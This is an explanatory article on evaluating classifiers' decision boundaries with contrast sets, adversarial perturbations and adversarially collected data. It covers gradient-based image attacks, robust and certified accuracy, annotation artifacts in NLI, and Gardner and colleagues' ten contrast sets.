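# Contrast sets and adversarial examples as tests of a model's decision boundary

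## What a decision boundary is and three ways of testing it

A classifier is a program that assigns each input one label from a fixed list. A sentiment classifier labels a film review positive or negative, and a digit classifier labels a small image with a number from 0 to 9. Researchers usually measure a classifier's accuracy on a test set, which contains examples with known answers that were kept out of training. This doesn't measure whether, after a small change to a test example, the classifier's label changes if the correct label changes and stays the same if it doesn't. A classifier's decision boundary is where it switches from one label to another, and researchers have several ways of testing that boundary near a given input.

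To build a contrast set, experts slightly edit test examples, usually so that the correct answer changes, without looking at any model's output. An adversarial perturbation is a small change, found by searching against one particular model, that flips the model's answer but ideally not a person's. Adversarially collected data consists of examples that people wrote, or a filter kept, because a given model answered them wrongly. Models tend to score lower on all three than on an ordinary test set, but the drops don't all reflect the same weakness, and distinguishing the weaknesses takes some notation.

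### Inputs, labels and distance

A classifier's input space is the set of all its possible inputs. For images of a fixed size, it contains every combination of pixel values, and for text, every string of words. Almost all of these inputs are meaningless, like static or jumbled words, and the pictures and sentences that people produce occupy a small part of the space.

Let f be the model, so that f(x) is the label it assigns to an input x, and let O be competent human judgement, so that O(x) is the correct answer, or gold label. This notation follows *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020), which calls O an oracle and allows it to return a "garbage" label for inputs that no person could sensibly classify. In that paper, f has no such label and must assign even static to some class.

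Nobody has direct access to O, so researchers approximate it by asking people and counting votes. Tramèr and colleagues counted an altered image as having a new label only when more than 70% of their human labellers agreed on one. *DynaSent* (Potts, Geiger and colleagues, 2020), a collection of review sentences labelled for sentiment, used the majority label from five paid online workers and gave a sentence no gold label when there was no majority. For "Good food nasty attitude by hostesses", three workers chose mixed sentiment and two chose negative. A model that calls the sentence negative is wrong by the vote, but its error is understandable. Any test that relies on human labels has some of this noise.

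The remaining component is a distance d(x, x′), which measures how far apart two inputs are. For images, d can be the number of pixels that differ or the largest change to any single pixel. Text has no equally convenient measure. Jia and Liang (2017) point out in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* that imperceptible noise cannot change what an image shows, but changing one word can drastically alter a paragraph's meaning. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020), which proposed contrast sets, left d undefined for text and relied on experts to judge what counts as a small edit.

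### The true boundary and the model's boundary

In geometry, a boundary is the surface between two regions. Gardner and colleagues define a decision boundary as the whole partition of the space into labels, meaning every possible input together with its label. The two definitions are equivalent in a continuous space, but the partition definition also works for text, where there is no surface to draw. The true boundary is the partition given by O, and the model's boundary is the one given by f.

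Most readers would take the sentence "I wanted to love this movie" as a complaint, so O labels it negative. Suppose a model has learned the rule that "love" goes with praise. Its f labels the sentence positive, as it does "I love this movie". The model's boundary therefore leaves on the same side two sentences that the true boundary separates. The same mismatch can occur with images. Tramèr and colleagues show that changing only 20 pixels can make a handwritten 3 look like a 5 to people, while a classifier trained to withstand small pixel changes still labels it 3.

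The two boundaries can diverge very close to ordinary inputs. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) took 100 photographs that their networks classified correctly. For each one, they searched for the shortest change that would alter the network's label, then for the shortest such change at right angles to it, and so on through dozens of directions. Each new direction reached a boundary only slightly farther away than the last. For a network with ordinary training, the changes became visible only beyond about the fiftieth direction, so in all the earlier directions f switched labels on a picture that looked the same to a person. For a network given adversarial training (training on perturbed images), the changes became visible at around the twentieth.

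### Two ways for the boundaries to disagree

The test starts from a pivot, an original test example x that the model gets right, so that f(x) = O(x). A slight change turns x into x′. If O(x′) is still the old label but f(x′) is a new one, the model is over-sensitive there, because its boundary runs between x and x′ where the true boundary does not. If O(x′) is a new label but f(x′) is still the old one, the model is over-invariant there, because the true boundary runs between the two inputs and the model's does not. With more than two labels, both answers can also change and still differ, as when people read an altered 3 as a 5 and the model reads it as an 8.

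Jia and Liang drew this distinction early, under the names "overly sensitive" and "overly stable". In their account, image classifiers are overly sensitive because they treat two pictures with the same content as different, while reading-comprehension models are overly stable because they treat "Tesla moved to the city of Chicago in 1880" and "Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881" as the same. But either error can occur in either medium. The altered 3 shows over-invariance in an image classifier, and Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, changed text classifiers' answers by swapping words for near-synonyms.

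*Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2021), a survey of the field, states that a model f should satisfy f(x′) = y when an edit preserves the gold label y, and f(x′) = y′ when the edit changes the label to y′. Doing well on one kind of edit is therefore little evidence of doing well on the other. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) gives the extreme case of a classifier that returns the same label for every input. No perturbation can change its answer, so it has no over-sensitivity but is over-invariant everywhere. With two labels, the opposite extreme is a model that reverses its answer at every edit, however trivial. If it got the pivot right, it would be right on every label-changing edit of that pivot and wrong on every label-preserving one.

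Both definitions need the word "slightly". Tramèr and colleagues note that without a limit on distance, over-invariance becomes trivial to demonstrate. Given an image of an 8, any unaltered image of another digit that the model mistakes for an 8 would count, even though this is an ordinary error and gives no information about the neighbourhood of the pivot.

### Why an ordinary test set can miss a wrong boundary

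Researchers usually collect one dataset, shuffle it, train the model on most of it and test on the rest. If the dataset lacks some kind of example, that kind will be missing from both the training data and the test data.

Suppose each point in a square stands for an input. The true boundary is a wavy line from top to bottom that swings to both sides of the middle, with circles on its left and crosses on its right. If the collected data happens to include no circles from the right half of the square and no crosses from the left half, a straight vertical line down the middle separates all the collected points. It also scores 100% on the test points, because they have the same gaps.

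We can use one collected circle as a pivot, at a place where the wavy line swings left, and label every point in a small disc around it. The points beyond the wavy line are crosses, but the straight line labels them circles, which is over-invariance. If we instead start from a collected circle just left of the middle, where the wavy line swings right, a short step across the middle reaches a point that is still a circle. The straight line labels it a cross, which is over-sensitivity. Gardner and colleagues motivate contrast sets with a similar drawing. They note that nobody can fill every gap in a real dataset, so it is more practical to fill small neighbourhoods around a number of pivots.

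Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout but fell to random guessing when position no longer matched shape, because it had learned to go by position. At least three rules fit the original data: go by shape, go by position, or count white pixels (the moons were smaller). No test set with the same layout could distinguish these rules. The same problem can occur with photographs of cows, where a classifier may do well by detecting grass but fail on a cow on a beach.

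For language, the best-documented gap is in natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) makes another (the hypothesis) true, false or neither. To build a large dataset called SNLI, its makers gave paid workers a premise and had them write one hypothesis of each type. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. Without the premises, it should have done little better than always guessing the most common label, which is right 34.3% of the time, but it got 67.0% of the SNLI test set right. Workers had tended to use words such as "nobody" and "never" in false hypotheses, and vague words such as "animal" and "outdoors" in hypotheses that were certainly true. The instructions may have contributed, because their sample hypothesis for the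 true case was "There are animals outdoors".

Gururangan and colleagues then split the test set by whether this restricted classifier had been right. DIIN, the strongest full model they tried, scored 86.5% overall, with 93.4% on the examples the restricted classifier got right and 72.7% on those it got wrong. Some of that gap is probably because the second group is harder in general, and 72.7% is well above guessing, so DIIN was doing more than matching telltale words. Still, the overall score overstated DIIN's grasp of the task, and the split was needed to show this.

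*Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) finds the same pattern in hypotheses written by language models. Classifiers that received only those hypotheses again did far better than they should have. In *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026), "not", "nobody", "no" and "never" were still the top cues for contradiction in a hypothesis-only model. Filtering does not easily remove such cues. Gururangan and colleagues observe that if one deletes every contradiction containing "no", the word remains mostly in the other two classes and becomes a new false cue.

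### Sorting the tests by two questions

The main ways of testing near a pivot differ in whether the edit changes the gold label and whether the people or program making the edit consulted a model. A test is model-targeted if its makers had information about how a particular model responds, and model-agnostic if they did not. The table gives a real example of each way of testing. The contrast edit is part of Gardner and colleagues' longer rewrite of a film review, and the perturbation comes from a film-review sentence that Jin and colleagues altered. Potts and colleagues took the adversarially collected sentence from a Yelp review of a business.

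| Kind of test | Does the gold label change? | Did the makers consult a model? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast edit | Usually yes | No | "it all fails miserably to create any meaningful connection" becomes "it creates a deep connection". Gold label: negative, then positive. |
| Adversarial perturbation | It is meant not to | Yes | "impossibly contrived situations" becomes "impossibly engineered circumstances". Gold label: negative both times. The model's label flips. |
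| Adversarially collected data | Either way; there may be no original to compare | Yes | "I was very mistaken, it was much more!" Gold label: positive. The model's label: negative. |

A contrast edit is designed to cross the true boundary, and it tests whether the model's boundary is in the same place. An adversarial perturbation is designed to cross the model's boundary, and it is a useful test only if it doesn't also cross the true one. Gardner and colleagues therefore call adversarial examples "almost the methodological opposite" of contrast sets. Either design can fail. For example, when Jin and colleagues had people label 100 of their altered film-review sentences alongside the originals, the labels agreed in 92% of cases, so a few of the perturbations may have changed the gold label.

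Whether the people writing a test set consulted a model affects how to interpret scores on it. Gardner and colleagues kept models out of the editing because editors who see one model's answers start tailoring their edits to that model's quirks. They do allow a few trial runs beforehand, to learn which phenomena deserve attention. Potts and colleagues instead used a sentiment model to find review sentences that it was likely to misjudge, and composed their first test set so that this model would score exactly at chance, 33.3% on each of three labels. That model's score on the set therefore reflects only how the examples were selected. Other models' scores are informative, but they depend on how far those models share the first one's weaknesses.

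Several real tests fall between the rows of the table. Jia and Liang appended a distracting sentence to a passage without changing the correct answer, and in one version they picked the sentence at random without consulting any model. That test keeps the gold label, like a perturbation, and is model-agnostic, like a contrast set. *Towards Linguistically Generalizable NLP Systems* (2017) describes a competition whose rules had "breaker" teams alter a sentence such as "I love this movie" so that they expected a system to get one version right and the other wrong. The breakers guessed at the weaknesses of models in general but did not consult one. On the Dynabench website, according to *Dynabench* (2021), workers edited a real review sentence until it fooled a live model. Such a sentence has a pivot, as a contrast edit does, but the worker could change the gold label or keep it.

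Other tests don't fit the definitions of O and d well. *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (2018) deletes words from questions one at a time while the model's answer stays the same. "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?" shrank to "Where did practice the Super Bowl?", and the model still gave the original answer with about 90% confidence. O has no sensible label for the shortened question, so the result resembles over-invariance but doesn't quite meet the definition. *A New Type of Adversarial Examples* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) drops the requirement that the altered input be close to the original. It runs standard attack algorithms in reverse to produce inputs that are very different from the original but receive the same answer from the model, and it also calls these adversarial examples.

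## Small pixel changes computed to fool an image classifier

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) computed the first adversarial perturbations, which were tiny changes to the pixels of photographs and handwritten digits that neural networks classified correctly. For every picture they tried, they found a version that looked almost the same but received a wrong label. They could also choose which wrong label it received, and they made AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, label a series of altered photographs "ostrich".

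Szegedy and colleagues called these pictures adversarial examples. They assumed that an imperceptible change does not normally alter what a picture shows, so O(x′) = O(x). Under that assumption, any change in the model's label is over-sensitivity.

### Searching for the change

Let x be an image, written as a list of pixel values between 0 and 1, and let r be a list of changes to those values. Szegedy and colleagues picked a wrong label l and posed this problem:

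minimise the length of r, subject to f(x + r) = l, with every pixel of x + r between 0 and 1.

The length |r| of a change r is Euclidean, meaning the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The label alone is a poor guide for the search because it stays the same around x and changes only at the boundary. Szegedy and colleagues therefore used the network's loss, which training reduces. The loss for a label is high when the network gives that label a low probability, and it varies gradually with the pixels. They minimised c·|r| + loss(x + r, l), where the constant c sets how heavily the size of the change counts, and adjusted c to find a small change that still produced the label l. The result is approximate, so a smaller change may exist.

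*DeepFool* (2015) defines a classifier's robustness at an input x as the size of the smallest change that switches the model's label to any other, rather than to a chosen target. This size is the distance from x to the model's decision boundary.

The other way to pose the problem is to fix a radius ε and look for the worst point inside it. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning Perturbation Sets for Robust Machine Learning*, write this as

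maximise loss(f(x′), y) over all x′ in S(x),

where y is the gold label and the perturbation set S(x) contains the points "considered to be equivalent to x". S(x) is often the set of images in which no pixel differs from x by more than ε, a distance known as the max norm or ℓ∞. If the smallest successful change by this measure is 0.02, a perfect search succeeds at ε = 0.03 and fails at ε = 0.01.

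Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced a one-step shortcut, the fast gradient sign method. The gradient of the loss is a list with one number per pixel, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as that pixel gets brighter. The method looks only at whether each number is positive or negative, and moves every pixel by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss:

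x′ = x + ε · sign(gradient of the loss at x).

A single long step takes only one gradient computation, but it can miss because the gradient may change along the way. Projected gradient descent takes many short steps instead. It starts from a random point inside the allowed range, moves every pixel by α according to the current gradient, pulls back any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value, and repeats. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson et al., 2024) uses ten steps of 2/255 with ε = 8/255 during training. Without the pull-back, a pixel that started 8/255 away from its original value could end up 28/255 away after ten steps.

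### A linear classifier with 10,000 pixels

Suppose a classifier multiplies each of an image's 10,000 pixel values by a weight of +0.01 or −0.01, then adds the results and a constant to get a score. It assigns one label if the score is positive and another if it is negative. One image scores 2.

The Euclidean distance from the image to the boundary is the score divided by the length of the list of weights. That length is √(10,000 × 0.01²) = 1, so the distance is 2, which is twice as far as turning one black pixel completely white moves the image. We can cover that distance by changing every pixel by only 0.02, lowering those with positive weights and raising those with negative weights. Each pixel then takes 0.0002 off the score, and 10,000 of them take off 2, which puts the image on the boundary. On the usual scale of 256 brightness levels, 0.02 is about five levels.

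Both calculations lead to the same point, since 10,000 changes of 0.02 have a Euclidean length of √(10,000 × 0.02²) = 2. If we instead measure distance by the number of altered pixels, reaching the boundary takes at least 200, because each pixel can change by at most 1 and shift the score by at most 0.01. Whether an image is close to the model's boundary therefore depends on the choice of distance d, and the same number can be small under one distance and large under another.

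The change needed per pixel also shrinks as the number of pixels grows. If the list of weights keeps a length of 1 and the score stays at 2, an image with n equally weighted pixels needs a change of 2/√n per pixel, which is 0.2 for 100 pixels and 0.002 for a million.

The direction of the change matters as much as its size, because the boundary is near in one direction and very far in almost all others. If we move each pixel up or down by 0.02 at random, most of the effects cancel, and the score typically shifts by about 0.02, a hundredth of the shift needed to cross the boundary.

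Goodfellow and colleagues tested a one-step change with ε = 0.25 on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s. The change raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. For a linear classifier, the one-step method is exact, meaning that no other change within radius ε raises the loss more. A change of 0.25 is visible, but people can still read the digits, which are almost purely black and white.

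They argued that deep networks fail for the same reason, because designers make them behave nearly linearly so that they are easy to train. With the same ε, the one-step method made a deeper network misclassify 89.4% of digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) reports that one-step attacks also produced error rates of about 63–69% on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

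The success of these attacks is only indirect evidence for the linear explanation, because a gradient can point towards the boundary even if the function bends on the way. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) divided networks into the pieces on which they are exactly linear, and found that an image and its adversarial version lay on different pieces. It also found that the function had more bends in the attack direction than in a random direction. The paper concludes that the linear explanation's basic assumption is false for deep networks. The 10,000-pixel example still shows how small changes can add up, but it is not an established explanation of why deep networks fail.

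### Robust accuracy asks whether any bad point exists

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs x for which f(x′) equals the gold label at every x′ in S(x). Since x itself belongs to S(x), robust accuracy cannot exceed ordinary accuracy. An input counts as a failure if f misclassifies any point in S(x), however rare such points are.

Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples as low-probability "pockets" that random sampling seldom hits. They added random noise to handwritten digits until people could hardly read them, and the network still labeled about half correctly. Computed changes about a sixteenth as large fooled it every time. Training on random noise is therefore weak protection. Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on two kinds of noisy digits, and the one-step attack still produced error rates of 86.2% and 90.4%. Adversarial training, which uses images made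 by the attack, lowered the error rate under attack from 89.4% to 17.9%.

A model can therefore have low robust accuracy and still almost never err on randomly altered images. *PRBench* (2025) is a benchmark for probabilistic robustness, which concerns how likely a random change is to cause an error.

No one can check every point in S(x), so researchers bound robust accuracy from above and below. An attack tests a finite number of points. If the model misclassifies any of them, it is not robust on that input, but if it classifies them all correctly, a better attack might still find an error. Accuracy under attack is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy.

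A certificate is a proof that no bad point exists. In the 10,000-pixel example, a change of at most ε per pixel can lower the score by at most 100ε. At ε = 0.01, the score stays at 1 or above throughout S(x), so we know the label cannot change without trying any points. For a deep network, such a calculation usually overestimates how far the score can fall, so some inputs without a proof are in fact safe. Certified accuracy, the share of inputs that have a proof, is therefore a lower bound on the share that are safe. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) notes that accuracy under attack is always at least as high as certified accuracy.

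The two bounds nearly meet for one small network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. At ε = 8/255, the public leaderboard RobustBench lists 32.64% accuracy under attack and 32.24% proven accuracy, but the network's ordinary accuracy is only 44.73%. More recent certified results at this radius are similar. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) lists about 35%, for networks with ordinary accuracies of around 50%. Certified accuracy is much higher at a smaller radius, and that paper's comparison includes a result of 62.7% at 2/255.

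### Current scores on CIFAR-10

Weak attacks make models look more robust than they are, so researchers now use a standard set of attacks called AutoAttack. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists the four attacks: two self-adjusting versions of the iterated gradient method, a search for nearby boundary points, and Square Attack, which needs no gradients. An input counts as correctly classified only if all four fail. *RobustBench*, the paper behind the leaderboard of the same name, reports that AutoAttack lowered almost all the robustness scores that developers had published.

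The table gives scores at ε = 8/255. All the attacked scores are upper bounds.

| Network | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training with iterated attacks, published in 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| Wu and colleagues, 2025 | 95.76% | 74.97% |

The last figure appears to be the highest credible one from 2025 or 2026. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) adversarially trained a transformer on real CIFAR-10 pictures and 50 million artificial ones. In April 2026, RobustBench did not list this network and still ranked the one from Bartoldson and colleagues first.

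*MeanSparse* (2024) adds an extra component to the network from Bartoldson and colleagues and reports a higher score, 75.28% under AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) still gives that figure for the most robust CIFAR-10 model. RobustBench has since cut it to 73.10%, using a gradient attack adapted to the component. That is slightly below the 73.71% of the network without the component, so the reported improvement may have come entirely from AutoAttack's difficulty in searching the modified network. An adapted attack also cut a MeanSparse score on RobustBench for CIFAR-100, a harder collection with 100 classes, from 44.78% to 42.25%.

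*RobustBench* (2020) excludes some kinds of defence, including classifiers whose gradients are zero and classifiers that behave randomly, because they often make gradient attacks harder to run without substantially improving robustness.

### Whether people still give the original label

These scores assume that the gold label is the same everywhere within the radius. Bartoldson and colleagues checked this by showing people AutoAttack images that had fooled their best network. They estimate that people give the original label about 90% of the time, and that the label no longer fits the other 10% or so. In one example, people no longer classified a picture labelled "horse" as a horse.

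If this estimate is right, a model that agreed with people everywhere would score about 90% on the benchmark, and the best networks are about 15 points short of that, rather than 25 points short of a perfect score. But the estimate comes from a small study of images computed against one adversarially trained network. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier work in which attacks on such networks misled people more easily than attacks on ordinary ones, so attacks on ordinary networks probably change the gold label less often. The share would also be different if the images came from a deliberate search for changes that alter the gold label, as when Tramèr and colleagues altered handwritten digits to change what people read.

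Pixel changes can also affect people's judgement without changing the gold label. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, had 38 people choose between two labels, such as "cat" and "dog", for pictures shown for about 63 milliseconds. Some pictures had changes of up to 32 brightness levels, computed to fool ten networks at once. As a control, the researchers added the same changes upside down, to show any drop in accuracy caused by poorer image quality alone. In another condition, neither label was correct, and they tested whether a change aimed at "dog" made people choose "dog" for a picture of, say, an aeroplane.

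The computed changes influenced people's answers, but Elsayed and colleagues had kept the changes small enough that, in their judgement, someone with unlimited time would still see the original class. The result therefore shows that hurried people make some of the same mistakes as networks, not that the true boundary had moved.

### Transfer between models

An image altered to fool one network sometimes fools another, an effect called transfer. Szegedy and colleagues tested two digit classifiers that labeled every training image correctly. Images that always fooled the first caused a 6.6% error rate in the second, and images that always fooled the second caused a 20.3% error rate in the first. Random noise of a larger average size caused no errors in either. Transfer also occurred between networks that had no training images in common.

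Researchers later found transfer between quite different kinds of model. Reviewing this work, Elsayed and colleagues mention examples computed against a neural network that also fooled a decision tree, a classifier that works through a sequence of simple tests. They also report that an example which fools five models is more likely to fool a sixth.

Adversarial images are model-targeted to different degrees, depending on the attacker's access to the model. An attacker may have the model's gradients, only its outputs, or no access at all, in which case the images are made using other models. Images made without access work like a fixed test set for the new model, but they were still selected for weaknesses in the source models. The new model does badly on them only to the extent that it shares those weaknesses.

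Transferred pictures are therefore a poor way to estimate robust accuracy. The second digit network had a 6.6% error rate on them, which gave a valid upper bound of 93.4%, but the bound was almost useless because the network got no pictures right when Szegedy and colleagues attacked it directly.

### Patterns that predict the label but are easy to erase

Adversarial examples may transfer between networks because attacks alter patterns that really predict the label and that separately trained networks therefore all learn to use. *MeanSparse* takes this view and attributes adversarial examples to "non-robust" features, which an imperceptible change can alter.

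The 10,000-pixel classifier shows how a pattern can be both useful and fragile. Suppose that in pictures of class A, the pixels with positive weights are on average 0.02 brighter than mid-grey and those with negative weights 0.02 darker, while class B has the reverse pattern. If a uniformly mid-grey picture scores 0, the average score is 2 for class A and −2 for class B. Individual pixels vary far more than this, say with a standard deviation of 0.25, so no single pixel says much about the class. But if they vary independently, the standard deviation of the whole score is also only 0.25, so the pattern is real evidence of the class and an ordinary picture almost never gets the wrong label. Yet shifting each pixel by 0.04 against the sign of its weight gives a picture from class A the average score of class B, while a person, who does not add up thousands of faint differences, sees the same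 picture as before.

Some evidence suggests that real perturbations contain such patterns. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) computed changes to the same image against many networks and averaged them, which cancelled much of the noise specific to each network. Recognisable shapes emerged, including a frog. This suggests that part of each perturbation adds features of another class, though the paper says other factors may also contribute. Other perturbations are harder to interpret. Goodfellow and colleagues found that the best change for fooling their classifier of 3s and 7s had no readily recognisable connection with either digit.

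The lower accuracy of adversarially trained networks on unaltered pictures also fits this explanation. Bunzel compared 96 adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design, and found that the adversarially trained networks were on average 7.6 points less accurate. If adversarial training makes a network rely less on fragile but useful patterns, we would expect some loss of accuracy. The loss could also arise because fitting every point within a radius of each picture is harder than fitting the pictures alone.

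## Expert-written contrast sets for ten language benchmarks

In 2020, Gardner and 25 colleagues built contrast sets for ten language datasets by editing examples in ways that usually change the gold label, whereas pixel attacks are meant to preserve it. They tested one leading model of the time on each dataset, and all ten scored lower on the edited examples than on the originals, by 4.6 to 25.7 points.

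### A neighbourhood that experts define

Given a pivot input x and a distance function d, the local decision boundary around x is the set of all inputs x′ with d(x, x′) < ε, each paired with its gold label y′. A contrast set C(x) is any sample from that set, typically one in which y′ differs from the pivot's label y. A model passes the contrast set if f(x′) = y′ for every member, and its contrast consistency is the share of contrast sets it passes. The pivot counts as a member in the reported figures, so a model that labels every edited input correctly but mislabels the pivot fails the set.

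Pixel attacks also use a neighbourhood of a test example, the perturbation set S(x), but they assume that every point in it has the same gold label, whereas the local decision boundary is only interesting where labels differ. Gardner and colleagues never set a value of ε for text, because they leave both the distance and the sampling to the experts who write the edits.

The editors first list the phenomena the dataset is supposed to test. They then draw pivots from the ordinary test set and edit them with that list in mind. The edits should be small so that any accidental cue in the pivot survives. In DROP, a dataset of questions about passages, questions about the order of events typically follow the order of the passage, so a model may do well without using the dates. If an editor changes the answer by editing only the dates, the order of the passage still points to the old answer.

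The editors were researchers who knew the datasets well and in most cases had created them. An edit usually took one to three minutes, or about 17 to 50 hours per thousand edits. Gardner and colleagues advise against using crowd workers, because the phenomena a dataset should cover are hard to explain to people outside the field.

### Keeping models out of the editing

The editors did not look at model outputs while they worked, so they could not tailor the edits to one model's weaknesses. A model's score on the edited examples can therefore estimate how it handles edits of this kind.

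The contrast sets were not fully independent of existing models. Gardner and colleagues recommend releasing contrast sets with a new dataset from the start, because people who write edits years later already know where existing models fail. They edited datasets that had been out for some time, and they acknowledge that existing models may bias such edits. The creators of two of the datasets, DROP and Quoref, had also used baseline models to filter out questions that the models could already answer. The pivots in these two datasets are therefore partly adversarially collected data, although the edits are not.

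Gardner and colleagues also considered having a program write the edits, but judged that it was very hard to move an example across the true boundary automatically, since this usually "presupposes a model that can already perform the intended task". Such models have since appeared, and *Zero-shot LLM-guided Counterfactual Generation* (2024) used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to write contrast sets. It compared them with the expert IMDb edits, among other baselines, and reports that the generated versions stayed close to the originals in wording and meaning. It also warns that a language model can introduce its own biases into the test, and suggests using generated edits to find a weakness and then having people write more edits that target it.

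### An edit to a review, a passage and a sentence

IMDb is a collection of film reviews labelled positive or negative. In one negative review, the viewer was "extremely tolerant", sat through the entire film and felt "quite sick by the end". The editor changed "tolerant" to "amused" and "sick" to "happy", which makes the review positive. Both versions open with the same remark about high hopes and a bad newspaper review.

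DROP requires counting, sorting or arithmetic on the facts in a passage. One passage describes how the Spanish regained Bahia, in Brazil, from the Dutch in the spring of 1625 and fought off another enemy that autumn. Many questions about such war passages ask which of two events happened first. The editors sometimes changed the dates to reverse the order of the events, which flips the answer without changing the question.

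A dependency parser finds the word that each word in a sentence depends on. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the phrase beginning "with" describes the talks. The editor changed the sentence to "They demanded talks with great urgency", where the phrase describes the demanding. To get both sentences right, a parser has to use the words after "with", because the sentences are identical up to that point. These edits were the slowest to write, at 10 to 15 minutes each, because few sentences allow both readings and the editor had to find a natural replacement phrase and then label the grammar again. Half of the 150 edits replaced a phrase that describes the verb with one that describes the noun, and the other half did the reverse.

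### Scores of the models of 2020

The table lists all ten results. The models were at or near the best available, and most built on pre-trained language models from 2018 and 2019, such as ELMo, BERT and RoBERTa.

| Dataset | Task | Model | Original test | Edited examples | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | Is a film review positive or negative? | BERT | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| PERSPECTRUM | Is an argument for or against a claim? | RoBERTa | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 |
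| BoolQ | Answer a yes/no question about a passage | RoBERTa | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| DROP | Count, sort or calculate from a passage | MTMSN | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| NLVR2 | Is a sentence true of two photographs? | LXMERT | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |
| MATRES | Which of two events in the news came first? | CogCompTime 2.0 | 73.2 | 63.3 | 40.6 |
| Quoref | Work out whom a passage refers to | XLNet-QA | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9 |
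| UD English | Which word does a phrase attach to? | Biaffine parser with ELMo | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |
| ROPES | Apply a stated cause and effect to a new situation | RoBERTa | 47.7 | 32.5 | 17.6 |
| MC-TACO | Which answers about timing are plausible? | RoBERTa | 38.0 | 14.0 | 8.0 |

The score columns use different measures. DROP and Quoref use F1, which gives partial credit when an answer overlaps with the correct one, and their consistency scores count an answer as right only if its F1 is above 0.8. ROPES and MC-TACO require an exact match. The number of edits per pivot also varies. IMDb has one, while BoolQ has 339 edits for 70 pivots, or nearly five each, and a model must get all of a pivot's edits right to pass. Gardner and colleagues therefore warn against comparing score drops between datasets.

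A parser can score well overall and still do much worse on particular attachments. The type of parser tested places 95.7% of words correctly on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of parsed text. In the sentences chosen for editing, the parser got only 64.7% of the targeted attachments right before any changes were made, compared with 78.95% for all prepositions in the same data.

These models are now several generations old. In *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* (2023), Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues trained 19 models of up to 13 billion parameters on the original tasks. The best score on the IMDb edits was 95.7%, within 0.3 points of that model's ordinary score. On the BoolQ edits the best was 79.3%, 9.9 points below that model's ordinary score. They also gave Flan-T5-11B, a model trained on many tasks at once, eight worked examples of each task. Its consistency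 was much higher than the 2020 figures on ROPES, Quoref, MC-TACO and IMDb, but it was high only on IMDb. On BoolQ and DROP, better ordinary scores did not bring a corresponding gain in consistency. Having the model write out its reasoning before answering did not improve consistency on any dataset.

### What consistency adds to accuracy

The parser and the ROPES model had almost the same consistency, 17.3% and 17.6%, but they behaved differently. Each original sentence had one edited version, so the parser's percentages convert to counts out of 150 pairs. It got 97 originals and 69 edited sentences right, including both sentences in 26 pairs, so it was right about exactly one sentence in 114 pairs. There were usually two plausible attachments and the edit switched between them, so being right exactly once generally means giving the same answer both times. The parser seems to have had a fixed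 preference for attaching "with" to "demanded" or to "talks", whatever came next, which is how Gardner and colleagues interpret the result.

Johnson and Marasović (2023), in *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?*, work out how much consistency to expect from accuracy alone. Take n pairs, and suppose that a model gets a of the 2n examples right. At least a − n pairs must then be fully right (or none, if a is smaller than n), and at most half of a. If the right answers fall at random among the examples, the probability of exactly c fully right pairs is

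(n choose c) × (n − c choose a − 2c) × 2^(a − 2c) ÷ (2n choose a).

The first factor counts the ways to pick the c pairs. The remaining a − 2c right answers must go to different pairs, since two in the same pair would complete it. The second factor counts the ways to pick those pairs. Either half of each of them could be the right one, which gives the power of 2. The divisor counts all the ways to distribute the a right answers. The average of this distribution is a(a − 1) ÷ (2(2n − 1)).

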